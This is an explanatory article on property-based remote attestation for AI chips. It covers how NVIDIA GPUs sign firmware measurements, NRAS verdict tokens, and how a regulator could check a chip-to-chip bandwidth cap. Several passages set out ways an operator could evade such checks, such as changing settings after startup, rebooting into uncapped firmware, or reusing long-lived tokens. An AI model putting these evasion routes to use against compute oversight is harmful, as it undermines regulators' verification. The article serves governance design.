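# Property-based attestation for AI chips: certifying what firmware does instead of which version runs

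## What does it mean for an AI chip to prove a property instead of an exact version?

Property-based attestation lets a computer or chip prove to an outsider that it behaves in a certain way, without showing exactly which software it runs. It is a form of remote attestation, in which a device sends a signed report about its own software to someone who cannot inspect the device directly. An ordinary attestation report identifies the software down to the last bit. A property-based report replaces that identification with a statement such as "this chip runs approved firmware and its bandwidth cap is on". *Property Attestation*, an IBM research report by Poritz, Schunter and colleagues, and *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, by Sadeghi and Stüble, both set out the idea for ordinary computers in 2004. It is relevant to AI chips because of newer proposals to regulate AI through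 the hardware it runs on.

### What a government might want to know about a chip

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips. Officials can count these chips, track them and forbid their export, which is much harder to do with an algorithm. Some laws already set rules based on computing power. The EU's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). But companies report these figures themselves. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) examined the rules in the EU, the United States and Britain and found that none of the three had set up an independent technical check on the figures.

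Ansari lists 20 hardware-level mechanisms that could help to supply such checks or act on them, groups them into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates each on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". They include counters for the operations a chip performs, methods for locating a chip by how long its replies take, licences without which a chip slows down or stops, and limits on how fast chips can exchange data. In such cases, a government would want to know whether a *governance property* holds, meaning a statement about a chip's behaviour that a regulator or treaty partner cares about, and the firmware's version number is at most a means of finding that out.

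Ansari rates remote attestation as near-term if it builds on security features that commercial chips already have, and as needing research and development if it has to withstand a hostile state that has physical possession of the chip. The same rating also covers licences that a regulator renews periodically. Ansari rates limits on chip-to-chip networking as speculative when the chip itself has to impose them. The ratings are based on Ansari's own reading of the published literature, not on an expert panel or tests.

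A cap on chip-to-chip bandwidth is still a convenient example of a property because it is a single number. The cap is meant to make big clusters less useful for large training runs, which spread their work over many chips that constantly exchange data. One proposal that Ansari describes would keep traffic below 1 GB/s outside a pre-authorised group of chips. Nobody seems to have worked out which threshold would stop frontier training but spare legitimate scientific computing, and training methods that need little communication are making any threshold less useful. Start-ups have already pre-trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

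Ansari considers verification the most technically demanding of the three functions. It has to give the outsider enough evidence of compliance while protecting commercial and national-security secrets. Exact attestation provides good evidence but protects secrets poorly.

### How a chip reports exactly what it runs

Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and controls it, for example by setting its clock speed and configuring its links to other chips. The vendor can replace it with an update, so a bandwidth cap in firmware lasts only as long as the chip runs firmware that imposes it. An outsider who wants to know whether the cap is in place has to learn something about the firmware.

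The usual tool for this is a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single bit gives a completely different one. With a sound hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. When a device hashes its own firmware or settings and records the result, that record is a *measurement*. The device's *configuration* is the full set of firmware and settings that its measurements describe.

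Poritz and colleagues describe how a PC takes measurements with the help of a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip. At startup, a first piece of code, which everyone has to trust, hashes the next piece and stores the hash in a protected register before handing over control. The next piece does the same for its successor, and so on up to the operating system. Software cannot simply overwrite the register. It can only extend it, by the rule

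new value = H(old value ‖ m),

where H is the hash function, m is the new measurement and ‖ means that one string follows the other. The final value thus depends on every component and on their order. Malicious code cannot erase its own trace, because the record dates from before it ran. Nothing in the process stops such code from running, however; the process only makes sure that a trace remains.

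The device signs its measurements before sending them to an outsider. It signs with a private key that never leaves the hardware. Only that key can produce a valid signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An operator could still save a good report in January and send it again in June, after changing the firmware. To prevent this, the outsider first sends a nonce, an unpredictable number used only once, and the device signs it together with the measurements. An old report then fails the check because it contains the wrong nonce. A correct nonce proves only that the device signed the report after receiving the nonce, and the measurements themselves may be as old as the last startup.

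Several parties take part in such an exchange, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, has published a common vocabulary for them. In Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an informational document and not itself a standard, the main roles are these:

| Role | Task | In the case of an AI chip |
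|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about itself | The accelerator |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence and issues a result | A service of the vendor, the regulator or a third party |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | A regulator or treaty partner |
| Endorser | Vouches that the device can measure and sign correctly | The manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements that approved firmware should produce (*reference values*) | Usually the manufacturer again |

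One organisation can hold several roles. A regulator that is both verifier and relying party sees every measurement. If someone else does the verifying, the regulator can rely on the result alone, which Birkholz and colleagues allow to be a plain yes or no. A short result like this, used in place of the raw measurements, is a *verdict*.

The route the evidence takes also affects who can see it. In what the RATS document calls the passport model, the device sends its evidence to the verifier, gets a result back and presents that result to the relying party. In the background-check model, the device gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and may see its contents. An operator that wants to keep its firmware version from a regulator would need the passport model or a way to encrypt the evidence so that only the verifier can read it.

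### An invented fleet

This example and its numbers are invented. A vendor sells an accelerator with four firmware releases, 7.0 through 7.3. An outside examiner has certified that releases 7.1, 7.2 and 7.3 each limit chip-to-chip bandwidth to 400 GB/s. Release 7.0 has no such certificate. A company runs 10,000 of these chips, with 1,500 on release 7.1, 3,500 on 7.2 and 5,000 on 7.3.

Under exact attestation, the regulator, acting as verifier, sends out 10,000 nonces and receives 10,000 signed reports. It finds three different measurements among them and compares these with the vendor's reference values to learn which release each chip runs. To learn whether the chips keep to the bandwidth cap, it also needs to know whether those three releases do, and the hashes don't contain that information.

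### The case against exact hashes

Remote attestation proves which file is running, but the verifier wants assurance about what the program does. Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004), in *Semantic Remote Attestation*, call this gap the most critical shortcoming of remote attestation. The file may have bugs or behave maliciously, and the verifier has to trust the vendor that it doesn't. Sadeghi and Stüble argue similarly that in nearly all practical applications, the verifier has no real interest in the specific configuration and wants to know whether the device offers certain properties.

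A verifier that relies on hashes would in theory have to analyse every operating system at every patch level. Haldar and colleagues point out that users install patches selectively and in varying order, so the number of possible programs grows exponentially. Ten independent, optional patches already allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

Scale is probably the weakest argument for property-based attestation on AI chips. Poritz and colleagues, who also raise it, concede that exact attestation works well in a company network where the machines have only a few stable configurations. Haldar and colleagues likewise accept that a verifier can follow a simple sequence of upgrades by updating its list. An accelerator whose firmware comes from one vendor in numbered releases looks more like these cases than like a home PC, and a regulator can manage a list of three hashes. But the list grows when an approval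 covers several components that change separately. With five driver versions and four versions of a board controller, the three certified firmware releases would make 60 combinations.

Updates cause problems even when the list is short. Sadeghi and Stüble make this point about *sealing*, a TPM function that encrypts data so that the device can read it only in one exact configuration. Installing a security patch makes the data unreadable, even though the patched system is at least as safe as the old one. Lists of approved software have a similar problem. Haldar and colleagues expect them to lag behind new releases, and expect users to delay patches to keep passing the check. If the vendor in the example released 7.4 to fix a security flaw, each chip that installed it would look unapproved until the regulator added a new reference value, so the operator would have a reason to delay the fix.

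Exact reports also help attackers. Anyone who receives or intercepts one learns the machine's exact hardware and software without having to investigate. Birkholz and colleagues give the same warning, using the example of a device that turns out to run a weak version of its firmware. Leaked reports from the invented fleet would show which 1,500 chips were still on 7.1, and an attacker who knew of a hole in that release could target them directly.

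Sadeghi and Stüble worried most about exclusion. A verifier that can see a device's configuration can reject configurations it dislikes, and they imagined content providers and large software vendors working together to shut out Linux. Exclusion can also happen without ill will, because a verifier without time to analyse everything will approve a few mainstream products and leave out the rest. Sadeghi and Stüble admitted that most complaints about trusted computing at the time were speculative. The worry is more plausible between rival states, since a treaty partner that sees exact versions could reject another country's firmware even if that firmware keeps to the agreed cap as well as the partner's own does.

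### Properties and their certificates

Sadeghi and Stüble informally define a property as something that describes an aspect of a platform's behaviour with respect to certain requirements. In their examples, a platform may have built-in measures that conform to privacy law, or it may strictly separate its running programs from one another. Two quite different configurations can have the same property.

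A device cannot work out its own properties from a hash, so someone has to supply the link. In their scheme a trusted third party, the *certifier*, evaluates a configuration and signs a *property certificate*, which they write as

cert(sk, S, P).

Here sk is the certifier's private signing key, S is the configuration and P is the property. The invented fleet needs three such certificates, one each for releases 7.1, 7.2 and 7.3, all with the same P, "chip-to-chip bandwidth is at most 400 GB/s". During a check, a *translator* takes the chip's measurement, looks for a valid certificate that pairs it with P, and passes on only P. The translator can be hardware, a program on the device or an outside service, and Sadeghi and Stüble sketch several designs.

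The chip therefore still hashes its firmware and signs the result, and the security of the scheme still depends on that, but who sees the hash changes. The certifier now has the hard task of determining what the firmware does. Sadeghi and Stüble leave the method of evaluation outside the scope of their paper, though they suggest it could resemble the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products. They also concede that determining or comparing the properties of a configuration is difficult in practice, if not impossible.

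Haldar and colleagues wanted to avoid this reliance on a certifier's word. In their design, a trusted virtual machine, a program that runs other programs under its control, analyses or monitors the code and attests to what it finds. The design needs portable code such as Java bytecode, which keeps much of its high-level structure. They say native code, which is written for a particular processor, is too low-level. That would rule out most chip firmware. The legal scholar Stefan Bechtold compared the two approaches in *Property-based Remote Attestation* in January 2005. He thought certificates were easier to implement and more widely applicable, but wondered whether any of these proposals would ever be used in practice.

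Sadeghi and Stüble set eight requirements for an ideal mechanism:

1. **Security:** the mechanism attests only configurations that a certifier has certified.
2. **Accountability:** participants can detect misconduct by the certifier, although they all have to trust it.
3. **Revocability:** the certifier can withdraw its approval selectively, for instance after someone has broken a security module.
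4. **Non-discrimination:** verifiers can neither favour particular configurations nor learn which one a device has.
5. **Unlinkability:** verifiers cannot connect two attestation sessions with each other.
6. **Availability:** a change of configuration that preserves the properties leaves sealed data readable.
7. **Privacy:** users control which properties their devices attest.
8. **Reduced complexity:** the additions to the security hardware stay simple and cheap.

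The list is designed for owners of personal computers, and a regulator could not accept all of it. If nobody could link two sessions, one compliant chip could attest 10,000 times in place of a whole fleet. A regulator who wants to count chips has to know that each attestation comes from a different one. Users also have little control over what to attest where the law requires a particular property. Non-discrimination is the requirement that applies best to AI chips, at least the half of it that hides the configuration.

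### What the regulator receives

Suppose each chip in the hypothetical fleet remains identifiable and only its firmware version is hidden. The regulator again sends 10,000 nonces. Each chip signs its measurements, a translator outside the regulator's control finds the matching certificate, and the regulator receives a signed verdict that contains its nonce and identifies the chip.

| Chips | Release | Under exact attestation the regulator receives | Under property attestation the regulator receives |
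|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 7.1 | The signed measurement of 7.1 | "At most 400 GB/s: pass" |
| 3,500 | 7.2 | The signed measurement of 7.2 | "At most 400 GB/s: pass" |
| 5,000 | 7.3 | The signed measurement of 7.3 | "At most 400 GB/s: pass" |

The regulator can reconstruct the whole table from exact reports, but verdicts give it only 10,000 identical passes, which would look the same if every chip ran 7.1 or every chip ran 7.3. When the vendor releases 7.4, the certifier signs a fourth certificate and the regulator's rule stays the same. A chip running 7.0 or altered firmware would fail, because no certificate pairs its measurement with the cap. The regulator could not tell from a bare "fail" which of the two the chip was running, and if 7.1 turned out to have a flaw, it could not tell from the passes which 1,500 chips were running it.

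## What does an AI chip measure and report about itself today?

Unlike the chips in the invented example, real chips may not measure everything that affects a bandwidth cap. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs are a well-documented case. Starting with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, they offer *confidential computing*, a mode that encrypts a customer's data on the way to and from the chip so that the company running the machine cannot read it. Before sending anything secret, the customer's software requests a signed report from the GPU to check that it is a genuine NVIDIA chip with approved firmware.

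NVIDIA publishes only part of the design. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed much of the rest using an H100. They added logging to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, intercepted calls made by the closed software and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. They could not look inside the chip's own processors, so some of their account is inference.

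### From a fused secret to a signed report

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each chip's fuses, which nobody can rewrite afterwards. According to Gu and colleagues, only one small security processor inside the GPU can read this *device identity key*. NVIDIA also issues a certificate for the key to show that the chip is genuine.

When the GPU starts, unchangeable code in the chip loads the first piece of firmware and checks NVIDIA's signature on it. Later pieces go through similar checks. This process, called *secure boot*, blocks firmware that NVIDIA never signed, which measurement alone does not do. But secure boot does not show which of several signed releases is running. If the vendor in the invented example had signed all four releases, the chip would accept both 7.0 and 7.3 unless another mechanism blocked old versions.

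The GPU then combines its fused secret with certain firmware measurements to make a second key pair, the *attestation key*. In outline,

attestation key = f(fused secret, firmware measurements).

The same chip with different measured firmware should therefore have a different attestation key, and firmware that loads later cannot sign with the old one. The device identity key signs a certificate for the new key. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, a list of the results its verification software can return, includes a check that the firmware identifier in this certificate matches the one in the report. The certificate therefore also reveals information about the firmware, so anyone who wants to hide the version from a regulator has to hide the certificate as well as the report.

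A check of the chip then runs as follows:

1. The verifier collects five certificates. The attestation certificate and the device identity certificate come from the GPU, and the driver supplies three more that lead up to NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier swaps that root for its own local copy, because a tampered driver could otherwise supply a false one. It also asks an NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
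2. The verifier sends a nonce, and the GPU returns a report signed with the attestation key. The report follows SPDM, an industry protocol with which hardware components authenticate themselves and exchange measurements.
3. The report contains 64 measurement records, each with a hash of some component, and a separate block of data that Gu and colleagues call opaque. This block identifies the driver and the VBIOS, which is the startup firmware stored in flash memory on the GPU board.
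4. The verifier uses these two identifiers to download two *reference integrity manifests* (RIMs), one for the driver and one for the VBIOS. A RIM is a signed file of reference values. The verifier checks the signatures and compares the chip's records with the values in the files.
5. If a record doesn't match, the verifier concludes that the GPU is not in the expected state. If everything matches, the customer can switch the GPU to ready and start work.

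This is exact attestation. The verifier must know the version to find the right manifest, and the version can also appear in the result. Intel's attestation service can check NVIDIA GPUs together with Intel processors. Its published sample result for two Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, lists the driver as 590.48.01 and the VBIOS as 97.00.D9.00.35 (Intel, 2026).

The manifests also cause the kind of delay that Haldar and colleagues expected from lists of approved software. A chip whose driver or VBIOS version has no matching manifest cannot pass attestation, even if nothing is wrong with the chip. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* warns that the manifest lookup fails for such versions and advises users not to use them if the problem persists. In the forum thread *H200 Confidential Compute Fully Supported?*, a prospective buyer pointed to a VBIOS version that had no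 manifest in NVIDIA's service, although another version did.

Today, a cloud customer controls the software that requests the report and wants a truthful answer. Under regulation, the operator would control that software and might want to mislead the regulator. The signature would still protect the report, because the key stays inside the GPU, but the regulator couldn't trust anything the operator's software adds or changes outside the report. Gu and colleagues also note that the threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe its wiring, but a rival state might well attempt these.

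The tools are also built around confidential mode. Intel's C client software, for example, requires it to be on. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026), of the company Confidential.ai, compared the same machine with the mode on and off. Turning it on reduced throughput by about 1 to 3% for well-configured inference and by 10 to 13% for training on eight GPUs. They attribute the whole training loss to encrypted traffic between the GPUs. A chip that signed reports without encrypting this traffic might avoid most of that loss.

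### What the 64 records contain

According to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the signed measurements include the VBIOS, the fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU at startup. They do not include the kernel driver, the software on the host computer that controls the GPU. The "driver" manifest is thus mainly a list of reference values for GPU firmware that ships with a driver release. A user in the thread had assumed that the report covers the driver, as the names of the two manifests suggest, and was surprised when a modified version of the driver's kernel module still passed the check.

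The user concluded that the host's processor would have to attest the kernel driver separately. Intel likewise describes a GPU report alone as an incomplete solution for confidential computing. For a bandwidth cap, this means the GPU's report cannot by itself rule out a driver that sends the chip unusual commands.

The reply gives only broad categories. It does not specify which fuses the chip hashes, or which record covers which piece of firmware. The manifests don't specify this either, because they give the records generic, numbered names. An outsider can see that record 12 has changed, for example, but not whether it relates to the chip's links.

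NVIDIA documents the measurements of some of its other products better. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explains each measurement of the ConnectX-8, a network adapter. Separate records hold hashes of the firmware, NVIDIA's settings, the equipment maker's settings and the hardware configuration. Others give version numbers and show whether anyone has used a debug token, a file that unlocks special functions for support or testing. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, which covers the older ConnectX-7, describes that adapter's first measurement as a hash of security parameters set by fuses and straps (fixed electrical connections). A similar table for the GPU would settle much of the uncertainty about its measurements, and NVIDIA could publish one without making a new chip.

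Even in the ConnectX-8 table, some records have no published reference value. One is the hash of the hardware configuration specific to each adapter, which the device signs but the verifier can't compare with anything. If a record like this included a cap, changing the cap would change the report, but a standard check would still pass.

Other parts of the GPU are also poorly documented. An NVIDIA talk and NVIDIA's patents name different internal processors as the one that produces the report. Gu and colleagues don't think this matters for security, since both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip. They also found signs that the startup sequence changed with Blackwell, so an examiner could not simply reuse an analysis of the H100.

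The researchers were more concerned about the control registers, small storage locations that set how the hardware operates. In confidential mode, a firewall hides most of them from the host. But when the researchers read the whole 16 MB register space four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads, 1,042 locations still returned a nonzero value. NVIDIA has not published what these registers do. Reading a register does not prove that the host can also change it, and there is no evidence that any of them controls link speed, but a certifier would still have to check both.

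### Where a bandwidth cap would show

Whether a report would reveal a missing cap depends on where the chip keeps it.

| Where the cap is | Would a change show in today's GPU report? |
|---|---|
| A fixed limit in firmware code | Yes, if the code is part of the measured VBIOS or driver-loaded firmware |
| A settings file that firmware reads at startup | Only if a record covers that file, which the public GPU documents leave unclear |
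| A fuse | Yes, if it is among the fuses that the chip measures |
| A setting that software can change after startup | Probably not |
| The speed at which a link happens to run | No published claim gives this speed |
| Debug state | Yes, as "enabled" or "disabled", but this does not reveal the cap |

Settings changed after startup are the most serious problem, because vendors already offer controls that allow such changes. NVIDIA's *NvLink Methods* lists software calls that set a bandwidth mode for NVLink, its fast connection between GPUs. AMD's *PCIe Control* describes a call that limits which bandwidths a GPU may use on PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its add-on devices. If the chip hashes its firmware at startup and the operator changes the mode an hour later, the hashes remain correct and don't show the change, so a regulator could not use them to confirm that a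 bandwidth cap set with these functions is still in place.

NVIDIA calls the values in the report "runtime measurements", seemingly only to distinguish the running chip's values from the reference values in the manifest. The term doesn't seem to mean that the GPU checks itself again for each report. Even a fresh hash of the code would miss a changed setting stored outside that code.

The other claims don't fill this gap. NVIDIA lists the chip's model and unique identity, its versions, whether secure boot is on, and the results of the signature and measurement checks. An optional field identifies the physical connections from a GPU to NVSwitches, the chips that route NVLink traffic. This could help a regulator work out how a cluster is wired, but it doesn't give the speed of those connections.

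Debug state matters because debugging can unlock functions that are normally blocked. Asad and Grunseid, for instance, had to turn on the GPU's debug mode to time individual commands in confidential mode. A regulator could reasonably reject any chip that reports debugging as enabled. That would close one way around the cap, but it would not show that a cap exists.

A designer could make a changeable setting visible in two ways. The chip could fix the setting at startup, measure it and refuse changes until the next reset. The setting for confidential mode already works partly like this. Gu and colleagues report that the GPU can store it in a memory chip on the board, and that a new value takes effect only after a reset. Alternatively, the chip could record that someone had lifted the cap. The ConnectX-8 has one bit that shows whether a debug token is in use and another that shows whether anyone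 has applied one since the last reset. A similar pair of bits for the cap would show that an operator had lifted it, even if they restored it before the next check.

A regulator would need similar evidence from other makers' chips. Google Cloud has an interface that accepts attestation reports from NVIDIA GPUs and NVSwitches, but this doesn't show whether TPUs, Google's own AI chips, can provide such evidence. Nor does AMD's bandwidth control show whether an AMD accelerator can sign its settings. For a treaty, what Chinese accelerators report would matter just as much. Researchers have also explored confidential computing on less common AI processors, where they generally have more freedom to customise the hardware, according to Gu and colleagues.

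### Stating the cap precisely

The property in the invented example's certificates, "chip-to-chip bandwidth is at most 400 GB/s", is too vague to certify. Suppose the accelerator has eleven links to other chips and one port to the host computer, each able to carry 50 GB/s in each direction. At full speed, the chip can exchange 12 × 2 × 50 = 1,200 GB/s.

A limit on data transfer between accelerators has to cover the host port, because data can travel through it to a network adapter and on to another accelerator. Asad and Grunseid describe NVLink and PCIe as separate encrypted paths on NVIDIA's chips, so a limit on NVLink doesn't necessarily affect PCIe. They also measured only about 10 GB/s per GPU over PCIe in confidential mode, because a single processor core does the encryption. Faster software could remove this bottleneck, so a low measured speed doesn't prove that the chip enforces a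 cap.

A precise version of the property for a configuration S could read as follows. From startup until the next reset, in every state that a chip with configuration S can reach, whatever commands the host sends, and for every starting time t,

Σᵢ [outᵢ(t, t + Δ) + inᵢ(t, t + Δ)] ≤ 400 GB/s × Δ, with Δ = 1 millisecond.

Here i runs over all twelve ports, and out and in are the bytes sent and received through each port during the interval. The chip may thus move at most 0.4 GB in any millisecond. The sum includes harmless traffic, such as training data loaded from the host, because the chip cannot generally trace where data from the host port ends up. To exempt harmless traffic, a regulator would need a way to identify it.

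Small changes to the wording make a large difference:

| Looser wording | What a compliant chip could still do |
|---|---|
| "Each link carries at most 400 GB/s" | Run everything at full speed, since no link can carry more than 100 GB/s |
| "The chip sends at most 400 GB/s" | Send 400 GB/s and receive as much, for a total of 800 GB/s |
| "Links to other chips carry at most 400 GB/s in total" | Exchange another 100 GB/s through the host port |
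| "Average bandwidth over a day is at most 400 GB/s" | Run at 1,200 GB/s for eight hours and stay silent for sixteen |
| "The limit at startup is 400 GB/s" | Raise the limit to 1,200 GB/s a minute later |

A certificate with the per-link wording gives no information about the firmware, because the wording is true of every possible firmware for this chip. A certifier could honestly sign it even for release 7.0. The startup wording is nearly as uninformative, because it excludes only firmware that starts with a higher limit.

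The averaging period is harder to choose. Suppose that in each second of training, the chips calculate for 0.7 seconds and then exchange data at full speed for 0.3 seconds. They move 0.3 × 1,200 = 360 GB each second, so a cap averaged over one second would not slow them down. With the one-millisecond window, the same 360 GB would take at least 0.9 seconds. If the chips could not calculate during the exchange, each step would take 1.6 seconds instead of 1. But a very short window could penalise brief bursts that are of little use for training.

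The property includes the words "whatever commands the host sends" because the GPU report does not cover the kernel driver. If release 7.2 starts with a limit of 400 GB/s but accepts a command to raise it, the release does not have the property, even if hosts rarely send that command. If the vendor removes the command, a measurement of the firmware code is enough to identify a capped chip. If the vendor keeps the limit as a changeable setting, the configuration in the certificate must include that setting, and the chip must measure it. Whoever examines the firmware has to determine whether a given release obeys the formula.

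The property also holds only until the next reset. An operator could pass a check with release 7.3, restart the chip with 7.0 and train without a cap until the regulator sent another nonce. The formula further assumes that nobody can load different firmware without a reset. A certifier would have to confirm that assumption for each chip model, because NVIDIA bundles some GPU firmware with its driver releases, which Gu and colleagues note makes the firmware easy to update.

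## Do vendors already issue verdicts instead of raw measurements?

A regulator checking an NVIDIA chip today would not have to compare the 64 records itself, because NVIDIA runs a cloud service that compares them and returns a signed verdict. But the verdict is about whether the chip is genuine and runs firmware that NVIDIA recognises. It does not cover bandwidth or any other governance property, and the detailed result still includes the exact driver and VBIOS versions.

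### From evidence to a signed token

NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) describes how the service checks evidence from a GPU against reference values and issues a signed *token*, a small file that its holder can show to others. An operator could therefore send its evidence to NVIDIA and give only the token to a regulator, as in the passport model. NRAS would then act as a translator in Sadeghi and Stüble's scheme, turning measurements into a statement about the chip.

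NRAS runs in what NVIDIA calls a secure, attested enclave, a protected area of a cloud machine that can prove which software it runs. NVIDIA collects the IP address of whoever sends the evidence and the GPU's unique identity. A country that used NRAS to hide its firmware versions from a treaty partner would still reveal them to an American company and give it some indication of where the chips are.

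According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the token format, each request produces one overall token and a separate detailed token for each device. The current version of NVIDIA's claims list, 3.0, divides the information between them as follows:

| Token | Type of information | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | Verdict | True or false for the whole request |
| Overall | Context | Issuer, subject, nonce, version of the claims list, and a hash of the detailed claims |
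| Detailed | Results of checks | Whether the signatures, certificates, nonce and manifests are in order, and whether the measurements match |
| Detailed | State of the chip | Secure boot on or off, debugging enabled or disabled |
| Detailed | Exact versions | Driver (for example 550.90.07) and VBIOS (for example 96.00.9F.00.01) |
| Detailed | Identity | Unique device identity, hardware model, maker of the firmware and, optionally, connections to NVSwitches |

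The overall token is close to the bare verdict that property-based attestation calls for, but it leaves out the device identity that a regulator needs to count chips. It has a "subject" field, but NVIDIA doesn't specify what it contains. The identity is in the detailed token with the firmware versions, so an operator can only share both or withhold both. NVIDIA could fix this without new hardware by moving the identity to the overall token or by putting the versions in a third token.

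The overall token might also reveal the version through its hash. A regulator that could guess everything else in the detailed claims could fill in each known firmware version, hash the result and see which hash matched. With only four releases to try, this would take almost no time. A random value in the hashed data would prevent this, but NVIDIA's public description doesn't make clear whether the data include one.

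NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims* describes a similar result for NVSwitches. The result includes the switch's exact BIOS version, its unique identity and, optionally, identifiers for its connections to GPUs. Hiding the GPU's version would not hide the switch's version.

### What a pass covers

NVIDIA describes attestation as proof that the GPU hardware is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware. That proof would not be enough in the invented fleet, because a chip running the uncertified release 7.0 would also pass if the vendor had published a manifest for it.

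A relying party can add its own rules. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its command-line tool shows that a user can run the verifier locally instead of sending the evidence to NRAS, and can supply a policy file with extra conditions. A regulator could use such a file to accept only releases 7.1 to 7.3 with debugging disabled, but the regulator would then need to see the version or trust someone else to run the tool and pass on only the answer. The local verifier still relies on NVIDIA's manifests and certificate revocation data.

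NVIDIA can change the meaning of the claims as well. One of them records whether the signature on the driver manifest is verified. In version 2.0 of NVIDIA's list, this claim was true only if

1. the manifest had the expected format,
2. its chain of certificates was valid,
3. none of those certificates had failed a revocation check, and
4. the signature was valid and the driver version matched the one on the GPU.

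In version 3.0, the claim has the same name but covers only the signature. NVIDIA moved the other checks to separate claims, which is tidier and gives more detail. But a regulator whose software still checked only this claim could accept a manifest whose certificate NVIDIA had revoked. Reading the overall result might avoid that problem, but the list doesn't specify how NVIDIA combines the checks into an overall "true".

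Version 1.0 of the remote service could also return the records that failed to match, with both the measured and expected values. The lists for 2.0 and 3.0 omit these records. The change makes the result more private but gives investigators less information about why a chip failed.

Even with a fixed list of claims, a verdict can change while the chip stays the same. The manifests depend on certificates that NVIDIA can revoke or place on hold, and the claims list includes a warning for a certificate on hold. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists a manifest status alongside the supported combinations of GPU, VBIOS and driver. If NVIDIA discovers a flaw in a release, it can stop vouching for that release without touching the machines. But a treaty based on these verdicts would also let NVIDIA decide, at any time, which of another country's chips still pass.

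### A joint verdict on processors and GPUs

The GPU's report doesn't cover the kernel driver on the host computer, so a fuller check has to include the host. Employees of Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, which would all take part in such a check, have proposed a combined result in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026). The proposal covers machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud that use NVIDIA GPUs together with Intel TDX, a processor feature that protects a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a physical one) from the company that runs the hardware.

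The result is meant to help a customer decide whether to send a secret, such as an encryption key, to the machine. It includes a status for the processor, the virtual machine and each GPU, and an overall status. The customer should release the secret only if the verifier trusts all the components and has established that they belong together. Without the second condition, an operator could combine a good report from one machine with a good report from another.

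This is still a proposal. The second revision, of 19 July 2026, is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF. It expires on 20 January 2027 unless the authors renew it. Its intended status is informational, so it would not become a standard even if the IETF published it. The definition of the overall status still contains a reminder from the authors to check another document. EAR, the general message format the proposal builds on, is also a draft.

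The proposal uses AR4SI (Attestation Results for Secure Interactions) for its ratings, a vocabulary from the IETF's work on remote attestation. AR4SI scores aspects such as hardware, configuration and executables (the programs that run) separately and groups the scores into tiers. A score of 2 is "affirming", scores from 32 are a "warning", and scores from 96 are "contraindicated", which means the verifier has found a reason not to trust that aspect. The "none" tier is for cases where the verifier makes no judgement. AR4SI has no category for what a chip is able or allowed to do, so a regulator could not use it to express a bandwidth cap without an extension.

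A sample token in the draft illustrates how much a verdict like this can leave out. Every component has the status "affirming", but the details are less reassuring:

| Component | Status | Details in the same token |
|---|---|---|
| Host processor | Affirming | The platform's security level is "OutOfDate", with two Intel security advisories |
| Virtual machine | Affirming | Secure boot is on and debugging is off |
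| GPU | Affirming | The verifier found no reference values for the fuses or for one group of firmware |
| Whole machine | Affirming | All components belong together |

The example was apparently assembled by hand, so it shouldn't be given too much weight. The GPU's model field decodes to GH100, a Hopper chip, while the measurement entries name GB100, a Blackwell chip. A real verifier might give the same evidence a lower rating. AR4SI has a warning score for genuine hardware with known vulnerabilities, which seems to fit the out-of-date processor better than the 2 it gets. Still, the format allows a verifier to issue this result, and a regulator that received only the word "affirming" could not know about the missing fuse values. If a vendor stored the bandwidth cap in those fuses, the verifier would have rated the chip without checking the cap.

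The proposal makes it easier to notice when the rules change. A result can list identifiers for the policies that the verifier applied, and the sample lists one for version 1.1 of an NRAS policy for GPUs. A regulator could accept only results that NVIDIA produced under a particular policy version. However, the list is optional, and an identifier is useful only to someone who can read the policy.

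The token also has a field where the verifier records whether the virtual machine meets a Microsoft-defined baseline. This field is the closest thing in the draft to a property certificate, because it names a set of requirements rather than a measurement. A field for a bandwidth cap could work the same way. The hard part would be agreeing on who defines the requirement and who checks the firmware against it.

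The draft isn't designed to hide configurations. For the host, the result includes the measurement hashes, and a verifier may attach the complete raw evidence. The GPU part can reveal less, because the only details it requires about the chip are the results of checks. The manufacturer, model, manifest identifiers and the chip's public attestation key are optional. Manifest identifiers could reveal the version. A new key on a known chip would indicate that the measured firmware had changed, but not which release the chip had moved to.

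Some of the assumptions don't suit a regulator interested in large training runs. Kostal and colleagues assume that GPUs do not share confidential data with each other over direct links such as NVLink. This sounds a little like a governance property, but the token contains no proof of it, and training on many GPUs normally depends on this kind of exchange. Kostal and colleagues also assume that the hardware stays the same after setup, and require the system to block changes such as plugging in another GPU.

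The sample token is valid for eight hours, so an operator could restart the chip with different firmware and keep presenting the token until it expired. A regulator could shorten the validity period or require a fresh nonce for each check.

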